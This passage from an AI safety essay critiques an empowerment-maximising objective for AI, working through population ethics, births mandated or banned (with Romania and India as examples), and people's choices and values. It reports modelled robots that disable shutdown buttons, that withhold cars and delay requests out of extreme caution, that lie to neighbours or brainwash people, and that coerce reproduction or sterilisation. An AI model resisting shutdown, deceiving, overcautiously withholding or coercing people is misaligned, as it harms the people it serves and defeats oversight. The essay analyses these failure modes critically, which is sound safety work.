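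None of the four conventions is neutral in this way, since two penalise births and two reward them. Designers could come closer by listing only the people alive when the AI starts and giving them zero bits after they die. A birth would then leave P at 7 unless it affected someone on the list. But the AI would have no direct reason to take the child into account, as with Yang and colleagues' bystander. Designers could add children to the list at birth, but an AI planning with the earlier list would not penalise a policy that left the next generation with 2 bits each instead of 10.

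In *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit describes the non-identity problem. A policy that depletes resources also changes when people meet and have children, so the people alive a century later are not those who would have lived under a more careful policy. If their lives are still worth living, the depletion has harmed none of them, because they would not otherwise have existed. Most people nevertheless think the policy is wrong. An AI that counts only a list of present people would give no weight to the policy's effects after everyone on the list had died.

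John Broome's *Weighing Lives* (2004) raises a logical problem for neutrality. Suppose an extra person could have 5 bits, have 10 bits or never exist. If adding the person at either level is exactly as good as not adding them, then the two levels must be equally good, but the person is better off with 10. Defenders of neutrality can reply that existence and non-existence are not comparable, so neither is better and they are not equally good either. An AI that ranks outcomes by P cannot use this reply, because P gives each outcome a single number and any two numbers can be compared.

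A narrower view, the procreation asymmetry, holds that a child's foreseeable misery is a reason not to have that child, but a child's foreseeable happiness is not by itself a reason to have one. Johann Frick, in *Conditional Reasons and the Procreation Asymmetry* (2020), compares this to promising. People have reason to keep any promise they make, but no reason to make promises just so that they can keep them. Similarly, people have reason to make the life of any child they have go well, but this doesn't give them a reason to have the child. Frick's account fits Heitzig and Potham's starting point, which is a duty to empower people, not to produce more people to empower.

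If the unborn are left out, P resembles the asymmetry for a single birth, because it heavily penalises creating a powerless person but barely penalises creating a very powerful one. Adding a ninth person lowers P by 7 if that person has no power, by 0.17 if they have 10 bits, and by about 0.0002 if they have 20 bits. P does not resemble the asymmetry over a whole population, because the small penalties add up and no amount of power turns them into a benefit.

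Heitzig and Potham say that P can be read as "negative aggregate disempowerment". On that reading, P is closer to the position David Benatar defends in *Better Never to Have Been* (2006). Benatar argues that the absence of suffering is good even if nobody exists to enjoy it, while the absence of pleasure is bad only if someone misses out. He concludes that any life containing some suffering is worse than never having existed. In P, any shortfall from unlimited power counts in much the same way as suffering does for Benatar. But Benatar holds that death is usually bad for the person who dies, because he distinguishes between starting a life and continuing one, and P makes no such distinction if it leaves out the dead.

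Critics argue that the asymmetry favours extinction. Any large future generation will include some people whose lives are miserable. If their misery counts against creating that generation and everyone else's happiness doesn't count in favour of it, it seems better to have no future generations. Jeff McMahan, who named the asymmetry in 1981, has found it hard to defend despite its intuitive appeal.

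Public opinion does not clearly support neutrality either. *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2024) reports nine experiments with 5,776 participants, who tended to judge that creating happy people was good and creating unhappy people was bad. The experiments measured judgments about welfare, so they cannot settle how to count options, but an AI that treated every birth as a loss would conflict with most participants' judgments.

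## Whether the objective would compel or forbid births

An AI that widened people's options would change how many children they have even without making rules about births, because people with more schooling, money and contraception make different choices about parenthood. The AI would have a reason to mandate or forbid births only if those free choices led to a population that scored poorly under its objective.

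### How wider options affect birth rates

In most countries, more educated women have fewer children, but this does not prove that education lowers fertility. Richer families may keep their daughters in school longer and also have fewer children for other reasons, and some girls leave school because they are pregnant. Many earlier claims of a causal link rested on associations alone, so Psaki, Chuang and colleagues (2019), in *Causal effects of education on sexual and reproductive health*, reviewed research from low- and middle-income countries for causal evidence. They found that more schooling leads to fewer children. The effects "tended to be small", according to *PROTOCOL: Causal mechanisms linking education with fertility, HIV, and child mortality* (2022), the plan for a follow-up review.

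More education can also raise fertility. Chen (2022), in *The Positive Effect of Women’s Education on Fertility in Low-Fertility China*, separated the effect of education from that of family background by using the expansion of Chinese universities, which affected women at different times and to different degrees. Each extra year of education raised the number of children a woman had by 0.14, or about 10%, and made her 3 percentage points less likely to be childless. Chinese fertility had been below replacement level since the early 1990s, so the result may not carry over to places where large families are common.

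Trials of contraception have also had mixed results. In Zambia, Nava Ashraf, Erica Field and Jean Lee (2014) gave some women access to contraceptives in private and others access together with their husbands. Women in the second group were 25% less likely to use a method they could conceal and 27% more likely to give birth. In a trial with more than 14,000 households in rural Burkina Faso, Pascaline Dupas and colleagues (2024) found that three years of free contraception did not lower birth rates. Contraception adds an option, but it changes the number of births only if people want fewer children and had been unable to limit how many they had.

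The Zambian result also shows that partners' options can conflict. Contraception that a woman can conceal helps her avoid a birth but leaves her husband less able to bring one about. The women who received access alone reported lower wellbeing, which the researchers thought concealment might have caused.

Survey researchers often use "empowerment" in its everyday sense of a woman's standing and independence, not as the information measure. *Women’s empowerment and remaining within ideal family size* examined East African women who believed their husbands wanted more children than they themselves did. Women with more social independence were more likely to stay within their ideal number of children, but women with more say in household decisions were less likely to. These are associations, and having children may itself change a woman's position. *First birth and the trajectory of women’s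 empowerment in Egypt* found that having children was associated with more say in decisions and more freedom of movement, in a society that ties a woman's value to her fertility.

An AI might change people's lives far more than a few extra years of school do. *A lot of people want kids*, an essay on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that people care about having families, not about spreading their genes, and notes that they accepted "sex without reproduction" when technology made it possible. If an AI offered many more attractive ways to spend a life, birth rates could fall a long way without anyone intending it.

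An AI that maximised the sum of everyone's bits would have a reason to withhold help that leads people to have fewer children. Suppose a woman with 8 bits is going to have three children who will also have 8 bits each, for a total of 32. Schooling and contraception would raise everyone in the family to 9 bits, but she would then choose to have two children, and the total would be 27. The AI would score higher by withholding the help, even though the help would give her and the two children more options. It would provide the help only if her expected number of children fell by less than about 0.44. Most of the education research finds small effects, which suggests that this condition would often hold, but the research does not cover changes on the scale a powerful AI could bring about.

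### A mandate and a ban in numbers

In this hypothetical example, eight people have 10 bits each, and one of them is deciding whether to have a child. This choice is worth one bit, so losing it halves the number of outcomes that person can bring about, from 1,024 to 512. The child would have 10 bits, and nobody else gains or loses any. The table applies each aggregation rule to a single period, with ξ = 1 for P. Heitzig and Potham do not discuss mandates or bans, and these figures are only arithmetic from the formulas.

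| Rule | Free choice, no child | Free choice, child | Mandate, child | Ban, no child |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 80 | 90 | 89 | 79 |
| Mean | 10 | 10 | 9.89 | 9.88 |
| Worst-off score | 10 | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| P, unborn left out | 7 | 6.83 | 6.68 | 6.83 |
| P, unborn at zero | −0.01 | 6.83 | 6.68 | −0.01 |

Free choice scores higher than coercion under every rule if the number of children is the same either way. An AI would therefore score higher by persuading people than by compelling them, provided that persuasion worked and took away nobody's options. It has a reason to use force only when the person would otherwise make the choice that scores worse.

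#### Forcing someone to have a child

Suppose the person would choose to remain childless. A mandate takes one bit from them and adds a child with 10 bits, so the sum is 89 with the mandate and 80 without it. If the AI is unsure what the person will do, the expected sum is still higher with a mandate unless they are at least 90% likely to have the child anyway.

The mandate lowers both the mean and the worst-off score, so an AI maximising either would have no reason to impose it. An AI maximising the mean would have reason to impose it only if it expected the child to have more than 11 bits. The mandate lowers P from 7 to 6.68 if the unborn are left out of the count, but raises it from about zero to 6.68 if the child was already counted at zero bits.

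#### Forbidding someone to have a child

If the person wants a child, a ban lowers the sum, the mean and the worst-off score. It also lowers P if the unborn are listed at zero. If the unborn are left out, P is the same with or without the ban. This is because the ban halves the parent's options, which adds 1/1,024 to the sum inside the formula, and a child with 10 bits would have added the same amount.

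If the person wants two children, P would be higher with the ban (6.83) than with both children (6.68). A higher ξ gives the parent's choice more protection, because the ban would raise P only if it prevented more than 2^ξ − 1 births. That threshold is three births if ξ is 2 and seven if ξ is 3.

A ban on everyone is harder to justify under P, because it also takes one bit from each person who would not have had children. If all eight people lost one bit, P would fall from 7 to 6, and the ban would raise P only if they would otherwise have had more than eight children between them. An AI could get a higher score by imposing the ban only on the people who wanted the largest families.

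The result also depends on the child's prospects. A child with 7 bits would add eight times as much to the sum inside P as the parent's lost bit does, so P strongly favours preventing that birth. The mean also favours a ban if the child would have fewer than about 8.9 bits. Under either rule, an AI that could not improve the child's prospects would have a reason to prevent births to people in poverty or births of children it expected to be severely disabled.

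Critics of population ethics have warned about this kind of reasoning. A 2023 essay on the philosopher William MacAskill, published on the academic blog Crooked Timber, argues that the field invites an interest in other people's reproductive choices, and that this is why it keeps becoming entangled with eugenics. The essay grants that MacAskill never explicitly proposes forcing anyone. In the example above, a formula designed to protect people with few options leads to a preference about who should be born.

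#### Beyond a single period

Over a lifetime, the results become more lopsided. A person might lose the choice for 30 years, while a child could have options for 80. Without discounting, and with 10 bits in each of those years, a mandate removes 30 bits from the sum and adds 800. If P leaves out both the unborn and the dead, a ban on one child adds 1/1,024 to the sum inside P in each of the 30 years of the parent's loss, but avoids adding the same amount in each of the 80 years of the child's life. The tie then becomes a clear advantage for the ban. Discounting narrows these gaps, because most of the child's years come later than the parent's loss.

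### Protecting a person's last bit

Heitzig and Potham include some protection against trading one person's freedom for the benefit of others. Corollary 4.1 of their 2026 paper covers a person who has one bit left, such as someone with a single free choice between two outcomes. If ξ is 1, nothing the AI does for one other person who also has one bit can make up for taking that choice away.

Two people with one bit each contribute ½ + ½ = 1 to the sum inside P. If one of them drops to zero bits, that person alone contributes 1. The other person's contribution can approach zero but never reach it, so the new sum is always above 1 and P is always lower than before.

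The general version of the corollary protects a person's last bit against gains to as many as 2^ξ − 1 other people who start with one bit each. With ξ = 2, the gains of three others can't outweigh the loss. With ξ = 1, the protection fails when two others benefit. Three people with one bit each contribute 1.5 in total. If one of them drops to zero and the others rise to 3 bits, the total falls to 1 + ⅛ + ⅛ = 1.25, so P goes up. ξ would have to be about 33 to guarantee one person's last bit against gains to eight billion others with one bit each.

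This protection does little for the reproductive freedom of someone who has many other options. Taking a person's last bit adds ½ to the sum inside P, while taking one bit from someone with 10 adds only 1/1,024, which is 1/512 as much. Giving another 0.006 bits to someone with 2 would offset that loss. An AI could therefore raise P by removing the choice about children from a person with many options, if this freed resources to slightly increase the options of someone with few.

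Even that calculation assumes the choice is worth a full bit. Because the measure is neutral between goals, parenthood might instead be one goal among 1,000. In that case, by the exchange rate Heitzig and Potham gave in 2025, the AI could make up for banning one person from having children by giving an equally powerful person two more options of any kind.

Heitzig and Potham relate Corollary 4.1 to minimal individual rights, while accepting that their axioms may look extreme because they imply so much aversion to inequality. But the corollary protects only an amount of power, and only from some trades, whereas a right to decide whether to have children would protect that decision however many other options the person had. The corollary also concerns gains to people who already exist, so it does not rule out justifying a ban on having children by the births it would prevent.

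### What coercion did in Romania and India

Governments have tried both to compel and to forbid births, and the results show that counting the harm as a loss of one bit of empowerment leaves much of it out. In October 1966, Nicolae Ceaușescu's government in Romania banned most abortions to increase the population. Abortion had been the main method of birth control, and modern contraceptives were hard to obtain. The ban exempted some women, including those over 45 and those who already had four children.

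Births rose from about 274,000 in 1966 to about 528,000 in 1967, and fertility rose from 1.9 to 3.7 children per woman. But women found illegal ways to end pregnancies, and by the early 1980s fertility was close to two children per woman again, even though the ban remained in force. The government responded with tighter enforcement, including gynaecological examinations at workplaces.

Nearly 10,000 women are thought to have died from unsafe abortions under the ban. In 1989, about 170 women died for every 100,000 live births, and the rate roughly halved in 1990, after the new government legalised abortion. When the regime fell, around 100,000 children were living in state institutions.

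Cristian Pop-Eleches, in *The Impact of an Abortion Ban on Socioeconomic Outcomes of Children* (2006), found that children born just after the ban did better on average at school and at work than those born just before it. Educated women in cities had been the most likely to have abortions, so the ban increased the share of children born into better-off families. Among children from similar backgrounds, however, those born after the ban did worse.

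The sum of everyone's bits could still favour such a policy. If each of Romania's roughly five million women of childbearing age lost one bit, the loss would be about 5 million bits a year. At 10 bits each, the 254,000 additional children born in 1967 would add about 2.5 million bits a year for the rest of their lives. Births stayed well above the 1966 level for years, so the gains would exceed the losses once the children were old enough to have many options of their own.

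This calculation leaves out the deaths, the injuries, the fear of pregnancy and the children in institutions. An AI with a good model of the world would include these only to the extent that they reduced people's options, so it would miss suffering that left options intact. Under P, the deaths would count in the ban's favour if the formula left out the dead.

India used coercion to prevent births during the Emergency of 1975 to 1977, when Indira Gandhi's government suspended many civil liberties. Officials had sterilisation quotas, and some withheld salaries, housing or licences from people who refused. Doctors carried out about 8.3 million sterilisations in the year to March 1977, roughly three times the previous year's total. An official inquiry later recorded more than 1,700 deaths linked to the operations.

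The campaign helped bring down the government in the 1977 election, and sterilisations fell below one million the following year. India's fertility declined only gradually, from about 5.2 children per woman in 1971 to 4.5 in 1981. Men had undergone about three-quarters of the sterilisations at the campaign's peak, but the coercion damaged vasectomy as a voluntary option, even for people who had not been targeted. Vasectomy never recovered its popularity, and women now undergo nearly all sterilisations in India.

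### Would other parts of the objective prevent coercion?

Defenders of the objective could reply that the example understates how many options coercion removes, because a state that enforces a rule about births has to monitor pregnancies, control medicines, punish doctors and restrict travel. This is a good reply when the AI maximises P. If ξ is 1 and a ban takes three bits from the parent, the ban has to prevent more than seven births of children with 10 bits each before it raises P.

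The reply is weaker when the AI maximises the sum. A forced birth adds 10 bits, so the parent would have to lose all their options to cancel the gain. The parent could lose less if enforcement also reduced other people's options. If the parent lost one bit, the other seven people in the example would each have to lose about 1.3 bits. A repressive state might well impose losses of that size, but a capable AI could look for enforcement methods that affected almost nobody except the parent.

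Social norms might also restrain such an AI. Heitzig and Potham expect their AI to follow norms that help most people reach their goals, because people rely on others following those norms when they make plans. In a society where people expect to make their own decisions about pregnancy, an AI that broke this norm would disrupt many plans. However, they offer norm-following as a hypothesis, without formal analysis, and say that a simple AI based on channel capacity would ignore norms. Norms can also pressure women to have children, and in a society like the one in the Egyptian study, an AI that followed local norms could reinforce that pressure.

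Heitzig and Potham also expect the AI to make binding commitments, since people can reach more of their goals when they know what it will do. A commitment never to interfere with anyone's decisions about children could therefore be valuable. But in the simplified case they analyse, the AI commits to the policy that would have maximised its objective anyway. If that policy included a mandate on births, the commitment would make the mandate more predictable without making it less likely.

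Suppose the AI uses soft maximisation and has only two possible actions, η is 1 and the degree of maximisation is 5, as in the 2025 simulation. If the unborn are on the list at zero bits, the odds that the AI would choose the mandate over leaving the person childless are more than a billion to one. If they are left out, P is higher without the mandate, but the AI would still impose it about 25% of the time. When a ban and free choice have equal scores, it would choose the ban half the time.

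These percentages get worse in a larger population. With 8,000 people instead of eight, one forced birth barely changes P, so the AI would be almost as likely to force it as not. It would have only about a 3% chance of choosing a policy that took one bit from everyone and had no other effect. A real AI would have many more actions to choose from, most of them not coercive. Even so, soft maximisation weakens the AI's preference for respecting one person's choice as well as its preference for extreme plans.

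### Forced reproduction in AI safety research

Few AI safety researchers seem to have discussed forced reproduction directly. Cannell's prediction about an AI that serves a narrow group comes close, but he does not say whether it would use force to end reproduction. In *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, he also gives a reason for an AI to leave families alone: children usually share their parents' interests and can help them live longer.

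In *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, the philosopher William D'Alessandro explicitly describes compulsory childlessness, though for an AI that follows deontology (ethics based on duties and prohibitions) rather than one that maximises empowerment. Many deontologists hold that the reasons against causing harm are much stronger than the reasons for providing benefits. Every new person will suffer some harm, so an AI that applied this principle strictly might conclude that creating people is wrong unless the benefits to them vastly outweigh the harms.

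Such a system would not necessarily interfere with people's decisions. But it might expect humans to use it to create enormous numbers of people, for example by settling other galaxies or mass-producing digital minds. D'Alessandro suggests that it could then act to prevent its own future wrongdoing, and that "sterilizing all humans by nonlethal means" might count as permissible compared with helping to create countless lives. He also describes milder possibilities, such as an AI that offers to help extend people's lives in exchange for a moratorium on projects that create more people.

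P can lead to the same policy just by summing over people, with no premise that creating people is wrong. If everyone has equal power, ξ is 1 and the unborn are left out, taking one bit from every person lowers P as much as doubling the population. If universal sterilisation took one bit from each person, it would raise P only if the population would otherwise more than double. But if parenthood is one of 1,000 equally attainable goals, the loss is about 0.0014 bits per person, and avoiding population growth of just over 0.1% would offset it. About 130 million people are born each year, roughly 1.6% of the world's population. This comparison ignores the effects of an ageing society, which could remove far more options than sterilisation itself. An AI that modelled those effects well might reject the policy, but it would do so because of the shortage of younger people, not because anyone had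 lost the choice to have a child.

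## How the objective can override people's choices and change their values

Having a child rules out some futures, and so do many smaller decisions. Buying a house uses up savings, and accepting one job usually means turning down another. An AI that scores people by their options therefore has a reason to resist choices that people want to make and to change the people who make them. Readers raised both problems in replies to Cannell's essay. Heitzig and Potham have since worked out how a robot with their objective would behave in several simple cases. Some of these behaviours restrict people, and others make the robot more deferential.

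### Options that disappear when people use them

Charlie Steiner, who writes about AI safety, objected in a reply to *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* that an AI whose only goal is for him to be powerful would oppose him using his power, because he might use it up.

Suppose a person has a voucher for any one of 16 things and no other options. Their goal-attainment power is log₂ 16, or 4 bits. Once they exchange the voucher, they have attained one goal and cannot reach the other 15, so their power falls to zero bits, whatever they choose and however much they enjoy it.

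A defender could answer that a choice people are never allowed to make doesn't count as an option. Heitzig and Potham's measure takes the robot's behaviour into account, so if the robot always refused to honour the voucher, the person's chance of reaching each goal would be zero. But the robot could still delay. If every request took 30 days, with ζ at 2 and a discount factor of 0.99 a day, the voucher would be worth 3.1 bits instead of 4. The robot would lose 0.9 bits, but as long as the person could change their mind while waiting, it would postpone the much larger loss that comes when the voucher is spent. It would score higher still if people were free to spend the voucher at any time but never wanted to.

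Cannell agrees that an objective focused on the long term favours saving over spending, but he thinks most apparent spending converts money into other forms of empowerment. In his examples, an evening with friends brings social influence, and a submarine trip brings knowledge and a good story. He counts an expensive meal eaten alone at home as a true exception. His argument accounts for many purchases, but only by valuing them for the empowerment they bring instead of for the buyer's own reasons. An AI reasoning this way would prefer that a person have dinner with an influential stranger rather than with an old friend who can do nothing for them.

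Cannell also suggests matching the AI's discount rate to the human one, so that it would give up some future wealth for options now. Suppose $100 would grow to $432 over 30 years. An AI with a discount factor of 0.99 a year would value that at about $320 today, compared with about $18 for a factor of 0.9. The lower factor weakens the case for investing the money, but it does not make the solitary meal worth buying, because a person with $100 tomorrow still has more options than a person who has eaten. Matching human impatience also undermines Cannell's main argument that plans for gaining power and plans for achieving a person's real aims converge as the discount factor approaches one. He acknowledges that too much adjustment would make them diverge.

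He also suggests using learned human values for the short term and empowerment for the long term. That would help with the meal, but the AI would again have to infer what people want from how they behave. Cannell expects this to be much easier for short-term wants, and he says the gap is why his title includes "almost". But many decisions, such as emigrating, giving away an inheritance or having a child, both satisfy a present wish and shape the next 50 years. The two parts of the objective could conflict over any of these, and the designers would have to decide which part prevails.

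Finally, Cannell expects a very capable AI to produce wealth for people directly, which would be more effective than making them thriftier. If he is right, the AI has less reason to interfere with people's bank accounts. This argument is weaker for things an AI cannot produce, such as the years of a person's twenties. An AI that maximises its score would also have a reason both to make money for people and to encourage them to save it. Cannell himself describes using clever words to steer people towards greater future power as "fairly low hanging fruit".

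One critic told Cannell about the spacecraft copilot that hovered when its empowerment bonus was too large. Cannell replied that the game was too short to test his claim. A real craft would run out of fuel, and its pilot could live for years after landing, so landing would be the most empowering plan. That seems right for the spacecraft, but the critic's worry about time limits remains. An AI that looks only a short way ahead will prevent useful sacrifices, and one that looks very far ahead may always favour people saving their money over spending it. A fixed cut-off also gives odd results for choices whose benefits arrive just before or just after it.

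### People who want fewer options

The same critic nearly began a research project on human empowerment but decided against it, partly because people sometimes want to commit themselves to something that limits what they can do. Tourists in a deep-sea submarine and environmentalists who volunteer to be tied to a tree both choose to have very few options for a while. Another reader of *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* pointed out that people may want less power in general, because they want others to have it, fear that it would corrupt them, or do not want to be able to destroy the sun by mistyping a command.

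Some of these choices can raise a person's score on Heitzig and Potham's measure, because it allows for human mistakes. If a gambler asks a casino to bar them, they lose one option but become more likely to keep the savings that their other goals require, so their score could rise. A monk's vow of poverty, however, closes off many goals, and the measure does not account for the monk's wish to close them off.

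The commenter JenniferRM imagined living adventurously for 500 years and then deciding that she wanted to die. Cannell replied that an AI devoted solely to her empowerment would never want her to give up, though she might by then be powerful enough to ignore it. She answered that the design had failed if she had to overpower or negotiate with the AI to get something she might validly want. The AI would also oppose any smaller reduction in her options.

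Cannell suggested that an AI serving all of humanity might accept some such deaths, because each would barely affect the total. Among eight billion people with 10 bits each, one death does make almost no difference to the sum of everyone's bits or to P. But the same is true when the person wanted to live, so the person's consent would play no part in why the AI accepted the death.

In a later reply, Cannell argued that preventing suicide is a sign of success. He imagined Bob, a happy man who becomes suicidal when a cosmic ray causes a benign brain tumour. Before the tumour, Bob would have wanted someone to intervene, and even while suicidal he would probably accept a cure. The argument is persuasive for a treatable illness that distorts what someone wants, but much weaker for a person with an incurable disease who has held a settled view for years. Another commenter noted that several countries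 allow euthanasia. The argument also depends on what Bob would want on reflection, which a measure of his options does not include.

### Changing what people want

Steiner compared the way a person's values develop to water running downhill. At each point people change a little according to what they currently care about, and they may end up with values that suit them. He feared that an AI that maximises empowerment would lead everyone to the same values. Whether someone began as an ordinary human, a sadist or a machine obsessed with paperclips, the AI would have an incentive to persuade or rewrite them until they wanted power for its own sake.

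Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain's algorithms, compared two plans. In one, the AI spends Monday gathering resources and gives them to a person on Tuesday. In the other, it spends Monday brainwashing the person to be hungrier for power, and the person gathers more resources from Tuesday onwards. Both plans leave the person with more options for the rest of their life. Byrnes could not see how the formula would favour the first plan for the right reason. Cannell again answered that a very capable AI would find it more effective to produce the wealth itself. If so, the AI would leave the person's mind alone because changing it was inefficient, and it might stop doing so if persuasion became more efficient.

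Cannell denies that the AI would have any incentive to change people's long-term aims, since greater power helps with all of them. But he concedes that it might want to change their discount rate to match its own. This is a large concession, because two people with the same ultimate aims could live very different lives if one cares about the next ten years and the other cares equally about the next ten thousand. Cannell accepts that, without some protection for personal identity, the AI would want people to make constant sacrifices for the long term.

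He expects identity to provide that protection, because an AI can only calculate a person's future power if it can find the same person in its predictions. Steiner replied that the AI would treat identity as a constraint and search for whatever gained the most power while still passing the identity test. If the test compared memories, personality and speech, for example, the AI could leave all three intact and change how much the person cares about their children.

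Cannell also says that much of what people enjoy, including most video games, already exercises their power over the world, so an AI would have reason to keep it. Steiner replied that friendship and status are more empowering than their opposites, but an AI looking for the most empowering life would not necessarily choose them. Byrnes added that people want to have fun and avoid suffering as ends in themselves. Cannell expects competition among uploaded minds to favour power-seeking values anyway. Even if he is right, that does not give an AI permission to change people's values in this way.

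The incentive takes a different form under goal-attainment power. A person's actual goal never enters the score, so the robot would neither gain nor lose by persuading a would-be musician to become an accountant, provided that both careers stayed equally attainable. It does gain from making someone better at pursuing any goal they might have. In an appendix, Heitzig and Potham note that a person's rationality may depend on their situation, which would give the robot an incentive to choose situations where people are more rational. Education and sleep would make people more rational, and so might a treatment that removed doubt, grief or divided loyalties.

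### Shorter menus and withheld dangers

People choose badly from very long menus, and Proposition 7 in Heitzig and Potham's 2026 paper gives the length at which a robot would stop adding options. It describes a person who wants one item on a menu of k and picks it with probability

e^β / (e^β + k − 1)

Here e is about 2.718, and β measures how reliably the person chooses. A person with β = 0 picks at random. The score is highest when

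k = (e^β − 1) / (ζ − 1)

With β = 3 and ζ = 2, the best menu has about 19 options. The table applies the formula to other lengths.

| Options on the menu | Chance that the person picks the one they want | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95% | 0.86 |
| 19 | 53% | 2.40 |
| 100 | 17% | 1.51 |
| 1,000 | 2% | −1.36 |

This is an improvement on maximising channel capacity, which would lead the robot to keep adding options forever. But with the ideal menu of 19 options, the person still gets the wrong item almost half the time. Raising ζ to 3 shortens the menu to about ten options and raises the success rate to about 70%. The best length also depends strongly on the robot's estimate of β, going from 6 options for β = 2 to 54 for β = 4.

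The proposition determines how many options the robot should offer, but not which ones. If 1,000 things are possible and the robot offers 19, it leaves out 981. Because the measure treats all goals alike, the robot has no reason to include the one the person wants. A shop with a search box avoids this problem by letting customers ask for things not on display, but the model has no equivalent.

Heitzig and Potham also expect the robot to restrict access to dangerous things. It would weigh the power someone gains from having them against the power they might lose by harming themselves, and provide them only if harm were very unlikely. It would be even more reluctant to provide the means to harm others. They offer this as a hypothesis and do not calculate how cautious the robot would be.

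The formula suggests that the robot would be extremely cautious. Suppose a person has 10 bits and would otherwise live for another 50 years. A car would give them an eleventh bit for one year, doubling what they can bring about. With ξ, η and ρ (which controls aversion to uncertainty) set to 1, the dead counted at zero bits, and a discount factor of 0.99 a year, the robot would withhold the car if it added more than about 1 in 80,000 to the person's risk of dying that year. Road crashes kill roughly one American in 8,000 each year.

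This caution comes from the formula's steep penalty on very low power, which lets a small chance of zero bits outweigh a large and likely gain for someone who already has plenty. If the formula left out the dead instead of counting them as having zero bits, a death would not lower the robot's score, and the robot would not have this reason to be careful. The formula also treats declining to provide a car the same as taking one away.

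### Misleading people about one another

Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that their robot might give people false beliefs about how others will behave. It would have a reason to do this when everyone could gain from cooperating but accurate expectations stop them from doing so.

Two neighbours, for example, could repair a shared well together. Each would turn up if they expected the other to, but each correctly expects the other to stay at home. With the well broken, each has 2 bits, and P is 1 when ξ is 1. If the robot falsely tells each of them that the other has already agreed, both turn up and repair the well. Each then has 3 bits, and P rises to 2, with no penalty for the lie.

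The robot might hold back if it expected people to find out, because they would then ignore its messages and lose the benefit of its help. An AI that was good at avoiding detection would have the least reason to hold back. Heitzig and Potham say it is unclear whether such behaviours are undesirable, since they occur only when they increase aggregate human power, but they suggest adding a penalty for misleading people. Someone who wants to base their decisions on the truth would object even if the well got repaired.

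### Pausing and destroying the robot

Proposition 10 is about whether the robot would let a person switch it off. In the model, one person has y bits while the robot is helping and x bits while it is not. The robot can enable or disable two buttons, one that pauses it and one that destroys it. A working pause button gives the person an extra bit, because they can choose whether the robot is running. A working destroy button adds another.

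The robot assumes that at each step the person will pause it with probability p and destroy it with probability q. A pause leaves the person y − x bits worse off until they reverse it, whereas destruction makes that loss permanent. Heitzig and Potham conclude that for most values the robot would disable the destroy button. It would enable the pause button unless p, q or y − x was too large.

In their numerical case, y is 100, x is 90 and the robot's discount factor is 0.99. If q is not negligible, the robot enables only the pause button as long as p is below about 1/11. When both x and y are large, they approximate the condition for allowing pauses as

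p × γ × (y − x) < 1

where γ is the discount factor.

However, the proof does not use the score that the rest of the paper derives. It gives a state with y bits the value −y^(−ξη), while the long-run formula gives it −2^(−ξηy). With the second expression and ξη = 1, the robot prefers a working pause button to none only if

p × γ × (2^(y − x) − 1) < 1

The table compares the two conditions. The final column is arithmetic from the paper's long-run formula, and Heitzig and Potham do not report it.

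| Bits that the robot's help adds | Highest p in the paper's approximation | Highest p under the long-run formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No limit | No limit |
| 3 | 34% | 14% |
| 5 | 20% | 3% |
| 10 | 10% | 0.1% |
| 20 | 5% | 0.0001% |

Under this version, the robot lets people pause it far less often. With 10 bits at stake, it would disable the pause button if it expected the person to use it more than about once in 1,000 steps. The limit for the destroy button is stricter. If the person almost never pauses the robot, it leaves the destroy button working only if q is below about 1 in 400,000. Under both versions, the more useful the robot is, the less interruption it allows, so the AI systems that people rely on most would be the hardest to stop.

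The robot in this model also learns nothing from the buttons, because it treats a press as a random event that removes its help. People usually stop a machine because something has gone wrong. *The Off-Switch Game* (Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) showed that a robot unsure of a person's goals can have a reason to let the person switch it off, because the person's decision is evidence about those goals. An AI that forms no beliefs about people's actual goals lacks this reason to defer.

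### Asking first, making commitments and obeying

The same objective also gives the robot reasons to consult people and do what they ask, without a separate rule requiring obedience. These results are a large part of the case for the proposal.

Proposition 8 concerns a person who wants the robot to do either A or B but sometimes gives the wrong order by mistake. The robot commits to acting once the person has given an order and confirmed it a set number of times. If the person fails to confirm, the process starts again. If the person makes a mistake 10% of the time, the robot does the right thing 90% of the time with no confirmation, 98.8% with one and 99.9% with two.

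Each request for confirmation takes time, which reduces the value of reaching the goal. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, the person's discounted chance of getting what they want is 0.891 with no requests, 0.964 with one and 0.958 with two. The robot therefore asks once and then obeys. If someone made mistakes very often, asking repeatedly would become counterproductive, because they would keep failing to confirm orders they meant to give. Heitzig and Potham note that a robot maximising channel capacity would not account for human mistakes and so would have no reason to ask.

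They argue that the robot must eventually obey, because otherwise the person could not reach the goal. But the proposition assumes a robot that cares only about the present. A patient robot would also value the choice the person keeps while waiting, so it would have a reason to ask more often before doing anything irreversible. This could be sensible caution before demolishing a house, but it could also mean months of delay for someone who decided long ago, as with the voucher.

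Proposition 9 shows that a robot which fully maximises the objective would never do worse by making a binding commitment, and would usually do better. Without one, someone who doesn't know whether the robot will keep holding a ladder may decide not to climb it, even if the robot would have held it. The proposition assumes one perfectly rational person who believes that the robot might do anything it has not ruled out.

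Heitzig and Potham extend this to a robot with several buttons, each of which commits it to a different behaviour. To label them, the robot sorts the person's possible goals into groups and looks for the behaviour that best serves each group. The person then presses the button that suits their actual goal, so the robot can follow instructions without having guessed what the person wanted. A household robot might end up with buttons for cooking, for repairs and for staying out of the way.

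An AI without beliefs about people's goals need not ignore their wishes, because people can convey them directly through instructions. But the robot chooses the button labels, and an unusual goal may fit none of them well. A button that tells the robot to leave someone alone permanently would appear only if it served enough of the possible goals.

### Following intentions can also erode agency

Mitelut and colleagues argue that the usual alternative, an AI that tries to do what people intend, would also threaten human agency. They reason that such a system looks for actions that a person, or a model of that person, would approve of. As the actions become more complex, people become less able to judge them, so the system can succeed by finding whatever it can persuade them to accept.

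Predicting how an action will affect many people's future choices also takes a lot of computation, which gives the system an incentive to simplify what people want. Mitelut and colleagues stress that this can happen without the AI seeking power or intending harm. The AI could simplify a person's wants just by recommending the same few things until the person stops wanting anything else.

People might not notice the change. Mitelut and colleagues review research in psychology and neuroscience that separates the feeling of being in control from actual control. According to one leading theory, the brain predicts the result of an action and produces a sense of agency when the two match. This works well for telling whether you or someone else moved your arm, but not for detecting that someone else has shaped your goal. Experiments with subliminal cues have suggested that people can feel responsible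 for outcomes they did not cause.

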